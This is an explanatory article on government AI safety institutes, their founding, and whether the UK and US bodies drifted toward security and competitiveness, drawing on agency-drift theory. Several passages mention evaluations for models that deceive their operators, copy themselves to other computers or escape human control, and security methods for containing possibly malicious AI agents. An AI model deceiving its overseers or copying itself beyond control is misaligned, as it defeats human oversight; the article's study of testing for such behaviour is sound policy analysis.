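# Mission drift of government AI safety bodies toward security and competitiveness

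## What government AI safety bodies are and how to tell whether their mission has drifted

Government AI safety bodies are public organisations that study the most capable AI systems and the harm those systems could do. Their staff test models (sometimes before release), do or fund research on making AI safer, advise ministers, and help write technical standards. The UK and the US announced the first two in November 2023, and Japan set up a third in February 2024. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) counted seven jurisdictions that had an institute or something close to one by October 2024. The British and American bodies have since changed their names and instructions, and observers disagree about how much their purpose has changed.

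### What the institutes do

Most of the work starts from evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do and how it behaves. Kore and Dhawan's *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes* describes several kinds. Automated tests measure a model's abilities across many tasks. In red-teaming, experts try to make the model produce harmful output. Uplift studies measure how much a model adds to what a person can do, and agent evaluations test systems that act with some autonomy. Araujo and colleagues report that by May 2024 the UK institute had tested whether models could help with cyberattacks, give expert-level answers in chemistry and biology, or take sequences of actions that people might struggle to control. It had also tested how well models withstood jailbreaks, which are users' attempts to get round the safeguards.

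The tests also inform research and standards. UK researchers worked on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe in a particular setting. In July 2024 the US institute published draft guidelines for developers on managing misuse, including how to set risk thresholds and guard against model theft. The institutes also work with one another. *The Importance of AI Safety Institutes* (Mohanty and Bharadwaj, 2024) reports that more than twenty countries affirmed the role of such bodies at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. An international network followed. It brought together experts from nine countries and the European Union, who first met in San Francisco that November, according to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a study by the think tank CSIS.

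None of the first three institutes had authority over the release of AI systems. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the institute's founding paper, said that it was not a regulator, would not declare any system safe and would not be responsible for companies' release decisions. Its access to models depended on voluntary pledges that the leading companies had made to the prime minister earlier that year.

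The paper gave several reasons for having a state body. Most tests of advanced models took place inside the companies that built them, and no outsider could verify the results. Some tests, such as those on weapons, need secret knowledge that only governments hold. Ministers could also hardly regulate a technology they did not understand.

### How governments came to found them

The UK institute began as the Foundation Model Taskforce, which Rishi Sunak's government announced in April 2023 and named after the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. The government's press release, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, put national capability first. It said the money would build "sovereign" capacity, speed the adoption of AI across the economy and keep the UK "globally competitive". It also presented safety as a condition of public trust and as a field in which the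 UK could lead. When ministers chose the technology investor Ian Hogarth as chair, Sunak still described the task as building leadership in "AI safety and development" (UK government, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*).

By September the body was called the Frontier AI Taskforce, and in November it became the AI Safety Institute. Hogarth and the research team moved to the institute. The taskforce's work on finding new uses for AI in public services and strengthening the UK's capabilities stayed in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Founding the institute therefore narrowed the body's purpose by separating safety work from industrial policy.

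Its launch coincided with the first global summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including China and the US, and the EU agreed to the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The declaration's central passage on advanced models names both "intentional misuse" and "unintended issues of control". An earlier passage lists fairness, privacy and bias mitigation among the matters governments need to address. The signatories also committed to developing public-sector capability for testing.

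In the US, President Biden directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement and standards agency in the Department of Commerce, to set up an AI safety institute. The National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee's *Findings & Recommendations: AI Safety* (2024) describes the institute's job as addressing safety concerns and carrying out directives in Biden's Executive Order 14110. NIST's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* lists its goals as advancing the science of AI safety, spreading AI safety practices and supporting related institutions. ANSI's *Commerce Department Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* (2024) summarises the risks it considered, which ranged from national security and public safety to individual rights. Japan placed its institute in an agency under the Ministry of Economy, Trade and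 Industry and planned to use other countries' research instead of doing its own.

All three founding governments, by executive decision, put their new body inside a department that also had to promote an industry. The American body was given about $10 million and a dozen staff.

### Safety, security and competitiveness

AI safety means preventing harm from AI systems, including accidents and loss of human control. A typical safety test checks whether a model will deceive its operators or copy itself to other computers. AI security, as these bodies now use the term, means protection against hostile or criminal use of AI and against threats to the state. One example is testing whether a chatbot helps an amateur make a chemical weapon. Competitiveness means strengthening a country's AI industry and its position against rivals. The US government's website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*,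 for example, says that the country is in a race it intends to win, and that whoever builds the largest "ecosystem" will set global standards.

Of the three, safety and security are the hardest to tell apart. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) distinguishes them by intent, with safety covering unintended harm and security covering deliberate attack. It gives an example from computer networks. A simple checksum, which is a number computed from the message, can reveal errors caused by noise on the line. It can't stop an attacker from altering the message and recomputing the number, so the sender needs cryptography. Both problems leave the recipient with a corrupted message, but they require different tools and often different specialists. A public institute whose staff were hired to think about attackers may therefore be poorly equipped to find accidents.

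*此安全非彼安全* (Zhao, 2026), a paper on why Chinese uses a single word for both safety and security, cites another rule of thumb, from the engineers Bloomfield and Rushby. Under this rule, safety concerns what the system may do to its surroundings, and security concerns what the surroundings may do to the system. The two rules give the same answer in most cases, but not in the most important one, a model that helps someone build a weapon. The person means harm, so by the first rule this is a security problem. But the system is harming its surroundings, so by the second it is a safety problem. It would also have been a safety problem under the UK's founding paper, which defined AI safety to cover deliberate as well as accidental harm and used "AI security" only for protecting AI systems from attack and theft. Work on weapons can therefore continue unchanged while its official label changes from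 one word to the other.

Other cases are clearly safety problems, at least in the older vocabulary, because no attacker is involved. One is a model that slips out of its operators' control. Another is a medical system that gives worse advice to some groups of patients, which Lin and colleagues use as their example of software that may be secure against data theft and still unsafe. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) compared focusing only on misuse to checking who the pilot is while ignoring the condition of the aeroplane. The main worry about a move to security is that government could stop addressing harms that have no attacker behind them.

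The meaning of "AI security" is still shifting, however. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, counts using information-security methods to contain AI agents that may be malicious as part of AI security. This definition treats the model as a possible attacker, so it again covers part of the loss-of-control problem, though it still leaves out bias.

### Drift, redirection, capture and a change of priorities

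Mission drift is a lasting move of a body's actual work away from its founding purpose, whether or not anyone announced it. Redirection is an open change of purpose ordered by a minister, president or legislature with authority over the body. Redirection can lead to drift, but either can happen without the other. If a minister declares that an institute will now serve national security, but two years later the same people are running the same tests for deception and self-copying, the minister has redirected the institute but its work has not drifted. An institute can also drift without an announcement if ministers approve only its cybersecurity projects, budget after budget, in which case there is no speech or order from which to date the change.

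Capture means that a body comes to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public, through dependence, shared staff or a shared outlook. Closeness to companies is weak evidence of capture. The UK institute's founding paper provided for company secondments and company-granted access, because the institute could not have done its job without them. Araujo and colleagues called the relationship with industry productively close but a possible threat to impartiality, and thought that a body inside government might face less of this risk than an industry-led one.

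The US center is a borderline case. Its own page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, describes it as industry's "primary point of contact" in government for testing and collaborative research. If a minister assigns that role, the change is redirection, even if companies welcome it. Showing capture would require signs that the center softens, delays or withholds findings to keep companies content, and these are hard to see from outside.

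It can be just as hard to tell capture from a sensible change of priorities. An institute might stop testing for some risk because the companies say they now test for it themselves. The staff may have become too trusting, or they may be following instructions, since the UK founding paper directed the institute to concentrate on research that nobody else was doing. Reviewers should check whether anyone outside the companies can still verify the results.

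The most common dispute concerns a body that drops research on bias and expands research on loss of control. Both were among the four evaluation priorities in the UK founding paper, together with dangerous capabilities and the strength of safeguards. The same paper let the institute adjust its activities within its headline mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from advances in AI. The change is simply reprioritisation if judged by that mission, but it removes one of the four original priorities if judged by the list. The paper said the list would grow and did not mention it shrinking.

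A shift in focus from bias to loss of control cannot be a move towards security or competitiveness, because loss of control is the part of safety furthest from either. The fairest description is that the mission has narrowed to its core. This amounts to drift if the change is permanent. A team ordered never to return to bias has lost part of its remit, but setting the subject aside for a year to deal with something urgent is only a change of priorities.

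Some bodies had mixed purposes from the start. The Centre for Future Generations' *The AI Safety Institute Network* points out that the EU's AI Office and Singapore's Digital Trust Centre have wider remits and must weigh safety against innovation and adoption. Their staff are doing their assigned job when they promote adoption. The same study warns that an institute's stated goals may differ from its visible actions, so comparing documents alone will not settle whether a body has drifted.

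### Six things to compare

A fair test of mission drift compares a body's present state with its founding state in six respects. The UK baseline below draws on the UK government's founding paper and Araujo and colleagues.

| Part of the test | Question | UK baseline, November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Name | What does the government call the body? | AI Safety Institute |
| Written remit | What have ministers or lawmakers told it to do? | Minimise surprise from advanced AI; safety and security both in scope |
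| Actual tasks | What do staff spend their time on? | Evaluations in four areas, foundational research, exchange of information |
| Money and staff | How much is there, and for which teams? | The taskforce's 2024–25 budget repeated yearly to 2030, if the need continued; the taskforce's researchers as the core |
| Publication | What reaches the public, including unwelcome results? | Findings shared with governments, companies and the public where safe and appropriate |
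| Independence of reporting lines | Who can give the body orders or suppress its work? | Part of the science ministry, with no separate agency in between |

Of the six parts, tasks, money and staff matter most in judging drift, because drift is defined by the work a body actually does. Publication matters partly because outsiders learn about the tasks from it, but a body that publishes less may be doing more secret work or just less work. Reporting lines show how easily the next change could come. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a study of weak points in AI governance, rates the UK institute's resilience as strained because it has no basis in legislation and because a political decision, not a technical one, changed its scope. That rating concerns how exposed the institute is to political change, and an exposed body may still be doing its original job.

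A body's name is the weakest evidence of whether its mission has drifted. When the Commerce Department renamed the US institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed a "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" (MacKenzie, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). *Position* (2026), a paper on the limits of behavioural testing, treats the same renaming as part of a retreat from checking for catastrophic risk before release. It groups the American and British renamings with the changing titles of the international summits, from "Safety" at Bletchley to "Action" in Paris and "Impact" in Delhi, and finds that the changes had separate causes but a common direction. This pattern is good evidence of how governments now want to talk about AI, but poor evidence of what their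 testers do.

The center's latest name is even weaker evidence of drift. On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered the government to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The order's effects extended well beyond AI policy. NASA, for example, began updating its communications, including Friesen's public explainer *What is Super Intelligence?* (2024). The center took its present name during this change in terminology. In November its staff asked for public comment on draft guidance for measuring uplift, the subject of NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), so at least this kind of evaluation work had continued through two name changes.

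Founding documents are better evidence than names, but people can reasonably dispute which document counts. In the UK, a later turn towards national capability is a departure from the institute's November 2023 paper, but a return to the original plan if the starting point is the taskforce of April 2023. The November paper is the stronger baseline because ministers wrote it for the institute itself and deliberately left the industrial functions elsewhere. Even in that paper, they promised that safety work would encourage adoption and deepen the UK's stake in a "strategically important technology", so competitiveness was never wholly absent.

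Drift is hard to judge in the US because the early record is thin. When Araujo and colleagues surveyed the field in October 2024, only the UK had published substantial work on concrete evaluations. The American institute had detailed plans and some signs of activity. Comparing its later work with its founding therefore means comparing practice with intentions, and an institute can fall short of its intentions because it lacks time or money, even if nobody has changed its purpose.

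## How a change of government changes an agency's mission

Ministers founded the first AI safety institutes by executive decision, and later ministers can redirect them the same way. Political scientists have studied such changes since the 1980s, mostly in American agencies that regulate pollution, trade and consumer credit. Their account starts from the fact that politicians must delegate the work of government to staff who have their own aims and whom nobody has time to watch closely.

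### Principals and agents

Economists say a principal-agent problem exists when a principal asks an agent to do something that benefits the principal and requires effort from the agent, but can't fully enforce the agreement. A homeowner who hires a builder has this problem, because only the builder knows what is behind the plaster. *Administrative Procedures as Instruments of Political Control* (McCubbins, Noll and Weingast, 1987) applied the idea to government. The principals are the politicians who set up an agency, and the agents are its staff, who may want to publish research, avoid trouble, or pursue the agency's cause further than the politicians intended.

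Politicians can hold hearings, order audits and question officials about their budgets, but this takes time, so they often wait for someone to complain instead. *Structure and Process, Politics and Policy* (1989), by the same three scholars, calls these complaints "fire alarms". If the people a policy should help can easily report that it isn't working, legislators don't have to keep watch. Fire alarms work better for a farm subsidy than for an AI safety institute. A farmer notices when a payment doesn't arrive. The public can't see that an institute has stopped running a test, though a company that dislikes a test will notice it at once.

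After a change of government, new ministers inherit their predecessors' powers over the agency. They can typically appoint and dismiss its head, change its budget, merge it with another body, change whom it reports to, and give it new instructions. Unless a law requires it, they do not have to use these powers for the agency's original purpose.

### Bureaucratic drift and coalitional drift

Bureaucratic drift happens when an agency's staff depart from the wishes of the politicians who founded it. *A Race for the Regs*, a study of how American agencies make rules, calls this a danger of delegation and traces the term to the political scientist Kenneth Shepsle. In a 1992 article, Shepsle discussed it alongside coalitional drift, which happens when the founders lose power and their successors want something else.

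Suppose a government sets up an institute to test whether people could lose control of advanced AI. If the researchers gradually turn to other questions because those are easier to publish on, that is bureaucratic drift. Coalitional drift occurs if an election brings in a minister who has the institute help domestic companies win exports instead. Both can lead to mission drift because the work moves away from the founding purpose, but in coalitional drift the staff are following instructions.

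Murray Horn and Shepsle pointed out in 1989 that guarding against an agency's own staff conflicts with guarding against the next government, so founders have to decide which danger is worse. Strong political controls restrain the staff, but the next government will inherit them. Keeping politicians at a distance limits what the next government can do, but it gives the staff more room to depart from the founders' aims.

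### A worked example

A numerical example illustrates the role of consent. On a scale from 0 to 10, a public body's emphasis on safety is 7, and a new minister wants it to be 3. The example assumes that the minister makes the proposal and that politicians care only about how far the result is from the level they prefer.

If no one else has to agree, the body moves to 3. Now suppose a law fixes the body's emphasis at 7, so the minister needs the consent of a legislator who prefers 6. The legislator will accept anything from 5 to 7, because those positions are no further from 6 than the current one. The minister therefore proposes 5. If the minister proposed 4, which is two points from 6, the legislator would refuse and the body would stay at 7.

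| Who must consent | Lowest level they would accept in place of 7 | Where the body ends up |
|---|---|---|
| No one | No limit | 3 |
| A legislator who prefers 7 | 7 | 7 |
| A legislator who prefers 6 | 5 | 5 |
| A legislator who prefers 5 | 3 | 3 |
| A legislator who prefers 3 | 0 | 3 |

A legislator who prefers level *L* will accept anything down to 2*L* − 7, so each point the legislator moves down lets the minister lower the level by two. If elections move the legislator to 5, the minister gets everything and the law no longer protects the body. This happens before the legislator reaches 3, where everyone whose consent matters wants the same change. A modest change in the legislature can therefore have a large effect on an agency, even if most legislators still value its work more than the minister does.

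The same arithmetic explains bureaucratic drift. Suppose the minister and the legislator who prefers 6 have agreed on a new law at 5, but the staff keep working at 6. The minister wants to force them down to 5, but the legislator prefers 6 and won't help. McCubbins and colleagues showed that this holds whenever the staff stay within the range between the politicians who can veto a law. Any correction makes one of those politicians worse off, and that politician blocks it.

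If the staff work at 6.5, both politicians want a correction, but they can't restore their original bargain. The legislator now compares each proposal with 6.5 and will accept nothing below 5.5, so the staff have raised the result by half a point.

McCubbins and colleagues found a real case in American air pollution law. Congress passed major amendments to the Clean Air Act in 1970. Courts then read the law as requiring the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to prevent significant deterioration of air quality, which mattered most in places where the air was still clean. The coalition behind the 1970 law could not restore its original policy, because the courts' version suited some of the politicians whose agreement it needed. In 1977 Congress instead changed how the EPA made rules, requiring it to keep fuller written records and state the basis of its decisions more clearly.

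The model assumes a single round of bargaining between people who know one another's preferences. McCubbins and colleagues acknowledge that repeated dealings allow more complicated outcomes. The model's single scale also leaves out changes that are not clearly a move toward either end. For example, a minister could keep an AI institute's budget for risk research intact but shift the work from accidents to hostile use. Whether the institute had moved on the scale would depend on what counts as safety.

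### How founders and opponents shape an agency

Because politicians can't rely on correcting an agency afterwards, McCubbins and colleagues expect them to constrain it in advance. The simplest way is for politicians to write into law exactly what the agency must do. This works poorly in fields where knowledge changes quickly, such as AI, because they can't list the right tasks five years ahead.

Legislators can instead fix the procedures an agency must follow, such as who bears the burden of proof. McCubbins and colleagues note that makers of medicines had to prove a product safe before selling it, whereas an agency that wanted to keep a chemical off the market had to prove it dangerous. Assigning the burden gives one side an advantage in thousands of later decisions that legislators will never see. Procedures can also slow an agency down. If it must announce a plan, collect comments and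 publish its reasons, the plan's opponents have time to call their representatives. McCubbins and colleagues describe such rules as a way to "stack the deck" for the groups that the founding coalition wanted to help.

The evidence for deck-stacking is mixed. *Administrative Procedures and Political Control of the Bureaucracy* tested it on a reform of the fees that Medicare, the American public health insurance programme for older people, pays to doctors. Officials had to invite comments on the new fees. The theory predicts that they would respond most to the doctors whom Congress meant to benefit, but they responded more to those who expected to lose money. Congress may still have influenced the reform in other ways. Comment procedures like this one would in any case do little to constrain an AI safety institute that issues no binding rules.

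In his 1989 chapter "The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure," Terry Moe argues that opponents who can't stop an agency from being created can often bargain over its design. He writes that "opponents want structures that work against effective performance." They ask for rights to appeal and delay, formal assessments of every decision's consequences, and appointment rules that let politicians interfere. This account comes from Wikisum's *Moe*, a summary with quotations in an archive of graduate students' notes on political science.

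An agency's supporters don't build an effective agency either, because they know they will lose power one day. They write rigid rules, limit the number of political appointees and hire professionals who will defend their own independence. Presidents then add more controls to suit their own priorities. One of Moe's examples is the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration. Trade unions burdened it with awkward mechanisms to force it to act, and business groups secured a fragmented structure.

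By Moe's argument, an agency that achieves little may be working as its opponents intended from the start, in which case its mission hasn't drifted. Moe also thought that founding choices usually last longer and matter more than later ones, which is a reason to look closely at what founders left out, such as a legal power to demand access to AI models.

### Getting round the need for consent

A minister who can't change the law can often still change what an agency does. In the earlier example, the law fixes the body at 7, the legislator prefers 6 and the minister wants 3. By asking for a new law, the minister gets 5. If the minister instead appoints a director who also wants 3, the director decides which projects start, whom to hire and which reports to finish, and within a couple of years the staff are working at 3. The legislator objects, but reversing the change would take new legislation,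 which the minister can block. Unless a court steps in, the minister gets more by avoiding the legislature than by bargaining with it.

McCubbins and colleagues make the same point about American presidents, who can dismiss the heads of executive agencies and issue orders without Congress's agreement. They conclude that Congress has more reason than the president to care how an agency is designed. Legislators have some influence over who takes a job when they must confirm the appointment, but they may have no say over a dismissal or a post left empty.

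Ministers have less freedom over budgets, because legislatures vote the money. Congress can also use a spending bill to forbid an agency to spend money on a particular case or investigation. But when a legislature votes a single sum for a department, the people who run the department decide how to divide it. A minister can then shrink a safety team and enlarge a security team without changing the total, so an outsider who looks only at the total won't see the shift.

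A president can also reorganise agencies. Presidents who can't persuade Congress to build the agency they want often create one on their own (Howell and Lewis 2002), and they can then give it work that an older agency used to do. This power helps a president who wants to set up an agency quickly, but the next president will have it too. *Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management* (2004) compares how long agencies last when their designers insulate them from presidents.

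Appointments do not always give a president control of an agency. David Lewis, in a paper first presented in 2007, argues that presidents also use government posts to reward supporters, and that filling an agency with these supporters can make it harder to direct. Someone chosen for loyalty may not know which of the staff's objections are genuine or how to get a technical project finished. In an AI institute, a director who couldn't tell a good evaluation from a bad one might find it easier to stop work than to redirect it.

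### How closely agencies have followed politicians

The best-known test of these ideas concerns the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American competition and consumer-protection law. By 1979 many people in Washington thought it was out of control. It had sued the largest oil companies and cereal makers, investigated undertakers and opticians, and tried to restrict advertising aimed at children. Senators rebuked it in public hearings. Over the next two years Congress halted the advertising rule and the most controversial investigations.

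Weingast and Moran, in *The Myth of Runaway Bureaucracy* (1982), argued that the FTC had been following Congress all along and that Congress had changed. The Senate subcommittee that oversaw the FTC lost nearly all its members after the 1976 election, and only two of its six members in 1977 had served on it the year before. To measure the members' views, they used ratings from 0 to 100 by Americans for Democratic Action, a liberal campaign group. These ratings alone predicted 82 percent of individual senators' votes on FTC issues. Between 1977 and 1979 the subcommittee's average fell from 57 to 26, while the average for the whole Senate fell only from 46 to 38.

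They then compared the ratings with the kinds of case the FTC brought between 1964 and 1976. When the subcommittee's ratings were higher, a larger share of cases fell under the Truth-in-Lending Act, a newer consumer-protection law, and a smaller share under older laws on textile labelling and the protection of small businesses. The commission's priorities moved with the subcommittee's views, even though Congress seldom held hearings about the agency. Their longer paper, *Bureaucratic Discretion or Congressional Control?* (1983), reported systematic congressional influence over the FTC's decisions.

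Weingast and Moran's explanation for the rarity of hearings is useful beyond the FTC. Politicians who never intervene in an agency may have lost interest in it, or its staff may already be doing what the politicians want for fear of punishment. These situations look alike from outside, so a minister's silence about an AI institute is poor evidence that the institute is independent.

The statistical evidence for this account is weaker than the narrative evidence. The case figures stop in 1976, before the subcommittee changed, so they can't show whether Truth-in-Lending cases fell sharply afterward, as Weingast and Moran's model predicted. The consumer movement could also have influenced both senators and commissioners, without either group controlling the other. According to Wikisum's *Weingast and Moran*, the original statistics had serious problems and had to be redone.

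An agency can also be slow to change course, as the FTC was after 1976. Michael Pertschuk, who became its chairman in early 1977, had been chief of staff of the Senate Commerce Committee and had written much of the consumer legislation that the commission enforced. He took office just as support for that legislation was collapsing. The FTC kept to the old coalition's programme for about two years, until the new coalition forced it to change. Weingast and Moran attribute the 1979 clash to the many cases already under way and perhaps to Pertschuk's refusal to compromise.

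Wood and Waterman (1991), in *The Dynamics of Political Control of the Bureaucracy*, tracked the output of seven federal agencies through the last years of Jimmy Carter's presidency and the first of Ronald Reagan's. In all seven, output changed when politicians used the tools they had for controlling the agency. Political appointments had more effect than legislation, budget changes, reorganisations or signals from Congress.

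This is stronger evidence than one agency's caseload because the timing helps separate the effects of different tools. But the period was unusual, since Reagan arrived with a clear programme for cutting regulation and appointed people who shared it. A less determined president might have achieved less. Output measures also capture how much an agency does better than how well it does it. Even so, the ranking suggests that a new director is a better early sign of a changed mission than a new name or organisation chart.

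### Why staff sometimes resist

James Q. Wilson, a political scientist who studied government agencies, thought that politicians had much less control than this. He wrote that regulatory agencies "operate with substantial autonomy", a claim that Weingast and Moran quote and dispute. His book *Bureaucracy* (1989) gives part of the reason. People who work together for a long time come to share a view of their central task. When most of them also believe in that task, Wilson says the agency has a sense of mission. Its staff will put energy into new work that fits the mission, and give less time and care to work that doesn't.

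Professional training also shapes what an agency does. Wilson noted that professionals care about the opinions of colleagues outside the agency as well as those of their bosses. At the FTC in the 1970s, lawyers tended to prefer cases they could win at trial, while economists wanted to know whether a case would benefit consumers. A chairman who wanted a different mix of cases had to deal with both groups, regardless of the Senate subcommittee's views.

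Herbert Kaufman's *The Forest Ranger* (1960) showed how an agency can build such loyalty on purpose. Rangers in the US Forest Service worked far from headquarters, among ranchers and loggers who had reason to win them over. The service gave rangers detailed manuals and inspected their work. It recruited people who already cared about forestry, trained them together and moved them often, so that few became attached to one district. Most came to want what their leaders wanted. These methods kept rangers from drifting towards local interests, but the loyalty they built could also make rangers hard to redirect.

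*What Motivates Bureaucrats* (Golden, 2000) examines how career officials responded when Reagan opposed the work they had spent their lives on, such as enforcing pollution laws at the EPA. Golden found more cooperation than defiance. Dan Wood's 1988 study of clean air enforcement credits staff with somewhat more independence. According to Wikisum's *Wood*, Reagan's pressure reduced EPA enforcement for a while. The episode showed that politicians could influence the agency, but also that the agency still had power of its own.

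AI safety institutes have some of what Wilson and Kaufman describe. Their researchers belong to a profession with its own standards, and many joined because they cared about the risks. But the Forest Service was more than fifty years old when Kaufman wrote about it, while the oldest AI safety institute began in 2023. Researchers at these institutes can also find other work easily. Those who object most to a new direction are likely to leave first, which makes the change easier to carry out.

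### The democratic case for redirection

Many readers will see nothing wrong with an agency that follows elected politicians. Voters who choose a party because it promises faster growth can fairly complain if public bodies carry on as if that party had lost. Unelected staff who are loyal to their agency's mission will also protect a bad mission just as well as a good one. Wilson's essay *The Rise of the Bureaucratic State* warned of officials with so much discretion that they no longer used their power for the public good. According to Wikisum, Moe in 1985 defended presidents' efforts to centralise decisions and appoint allies, arguing that a neutral bureaucracy means a weak president.

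The argument is strongest for bodies that ministers create without a law. Sunak's government wrote the UK institute's founding paper on its own authority, and a later government has the same right to write another. Responding to a new government is therefore not a failure in itself, even when it causes mission drift. A critic also has to show, for instance, that the public still faces a risk the body has stopped checking for and that nobody else is checking for it.

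It also matters whom an agency responds to. The FTC followed a subcommittee whose views moved much further than the Senate's, and Weingast and Moran concluded that committees "may be quite unrepresentative of Congress as a whole." *Democratic Rulemaking* (de Figueiredo and Stiglitz, 2015) therefore treats voters' preferences as a separate standard for judging agencies' actions. A minister who uses appointments to make a statutory duty ineffective has an even weaker claim to be acting for voters, because they also elected the legislature that imposed the duty.

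The case for redirection is better when a minister announces that an institute will now concentrate on crime and national security, because voters can then judge the minister for the change. They can't do that if the minister lets the safety team's posts go unfilled and says that nothing has changed.

A government can also do damage that its successors can't quickly undo. In *The Strongman Presidency*, an interview with the newsletter Statecraft, Moe argued that a government that tears down the capacity of public agencies undermines democracy, because elections matter less if the winners can't carry out what they promised. A minister who wants to restore an AI safety institute's earlier mission can rewrite its remit quickly, but rebuilding a team that knows how to test advanced models and that companies trust with access could take most of a parliamentary term.

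## How the UK institute's remit was rewritten, and what happened to its work

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, Britain's technology secretary, told the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. He could change its purpose without a vote in Parliament because it had been set up without a law by Rishi Sunak's government, which Kyle's Labour Party defeated in the July 2024 election.

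### What Kyle told Parliament

Ten days after Munich, Kyle explained the change in two documents, one of them a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the House of Commons committee that oversaw his department. Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on "serious AI risks with security implications", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, which Kyle said the department was dealing with elsewhere.

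Kyle also gave the institute a leading role in testing models from any country, whether open (available for anyone to download) or closed. A new criminal misuse team would do research with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. Kyle named defence and security partners too, including the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, part of the Ministry of Defence, and the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's technical authority on cyber defence.

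Near the end of the letter, Kyle cited the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and warned that danger might come from "the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them. He announced no new team or programme to address this risk and never used the phrase "loss of control", but the passage kept that subject within the institute's remit.

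The other document, a written statement to Parliament on the same day, covers much the same ground, but Kyle (2025) began it with the government's plan for growing the AI industry and argued that the plan would fail unless someone dealt with the risks. According to the original announcement, reprinted by the defence trade body ADS as *UK AI Security Institute established*, a "revitalised" institute would raise public confidence in AI and so speed its adoption across the economy.

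### The new wording beside the old

The UK government's founding paper for the institute, published in November 2023, set four priorities for its early tests. The table compares the paper with Kyle's letter and statement.

| Subject | Founding paper, November 2023 | Kyle's documents, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | Part of the first priority, dual-use capabilities | The leading examples of the institute's work |
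| Other crime | Cyber-criminality, under the same priority | Fraud and child sexual abuse, with a new team |
| Bias and discrimination | Part of the second priority, societal impacts | Outside the institute's focus |
| Psychological harm and privacy | Part of the second priority | No mention |
| Loss of control | The fourth priority, with deception and self-copying as examples | A paragraph on risks from "the models themselves" |
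| Open models | In scope | In scope, whatever their country of origin |
| Defence and security partners | A general promise to draw on their expertise | A list of named organisations |
| Adoption of AI | A benefit that safer AI would bring | The same argument, with more prominence |

Bias is the only one of these subjects that Kyle removed by name. Sunak's ministers had planned tests for biased outputs and systemic discrimination, and had suggested that the institute might build tools to check training data for bias.

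The exclusion of freedom of speech is stranger because none of the four priorities mentioned it. The closest subjects were disinformation, manipulation and effects on democracy. Kyle wrote in the letter that the institute would not focus on "issues such as" bias or freedom of speech, but he did not make clear whether research into chatbots' ability to sway voters should continue.

The new remit added fraud and child sexual abuse. These fit awkwardly with the founding paper's instruction to focus on the most advanced AI, because criminals can often commit such offences with older or cheaper models. However, Sunak's ministers had allowed the institute to test specialised systems with a high potential for harm.

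Several other changes were smaller than they looked. The institute already had permission to examine open models and to work with the defence and national security community. Ministers had also argued since 2023 that safer AI would encourage people to use it. Kyle gave these points more emphasis.

The intended audience for the institute's work also shifted a little. The founding paper proposed helping to set up a way for academics and the public to report harm from AI systems already in use. Kyle's documents don't include this proposal, and he promised instead to share the institute's research with Britain's allies.

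### The argument over whether anything had changed

Kyle told Parliament that the new name reflected priorities the team had "always focused on". Ian Hogarth, who had chaired the body since it was a taskforce, also said that the institute's focus "from the start has been on security", according to Sims in the trade magazine *Security Matters*.

Computing's *UK’s AI Safety Institute drops ‘safety’* reported Kyle's assurance that the work "won't change", but presented the renaming as a further hint that Britain would follow the US towards innovation with little regulation. The inference is weak because the institute had no power to make companies do anything, so renaming it didn't relax any rules.

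The Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body that studies AI's effects on society, objected to the removal of bias from the UK institute's remit. It had a particular stake in the subject because the UK institute's founding paper had named it among the organisations whose work the tests of societal impacts would build on. The objection concerns people whom AI harms unintentionally, such as job applicants whom a biased model ranks too low.

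The AI Now Institute, an American research group, was worried about the new partners. Its *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* treats the link with the defence laboratory as a sign that the government was turning towards using frontier AI in defence and national security. Big AI companies had recently announced that they would supply models for such uses. AI Now argued that these models have weaknesses attackers can exploit, so putting them into the security services could make the country less secure.

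Kyle and Hogarth were mostly right about how the institute had treated bias in practice, but wrong about its remit. Bias was not among the early tests that Araujo and colleagues described in 2024, although societal impacts had been one of the institute's four priorities, formally equal to loss of control. Kyle cancelled a plan that the institute had barely begun to carry out, and it is impossible to know how much the institute would have done.

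Kyle answered that the department would handle bias through other programmes. These included the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports the development of remedies for bias and discrimination, and work on AI assurance, meaning ways of checking that organisations adopt AI responsibly. Neither directly replaces an institute with its own testers and early access to the leading models, since someone can build a good tool for detecting bias in hiring software without learning anything about the next frontier model.

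AI Now's prediction is harder to check. Kyle described the work with the defence laboratory as assessing "dual-use" scientific capabilities, meaning those with both peaceful and military applications. This testing falls within the founding paper's first priority. The prediction would be better supported if institute staff were helping the armed forces use models, or playing down faults in models the forces had bought. Neither of Kyle's documents describes anything like this, though much of this work would be secret.

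### What the staff did next

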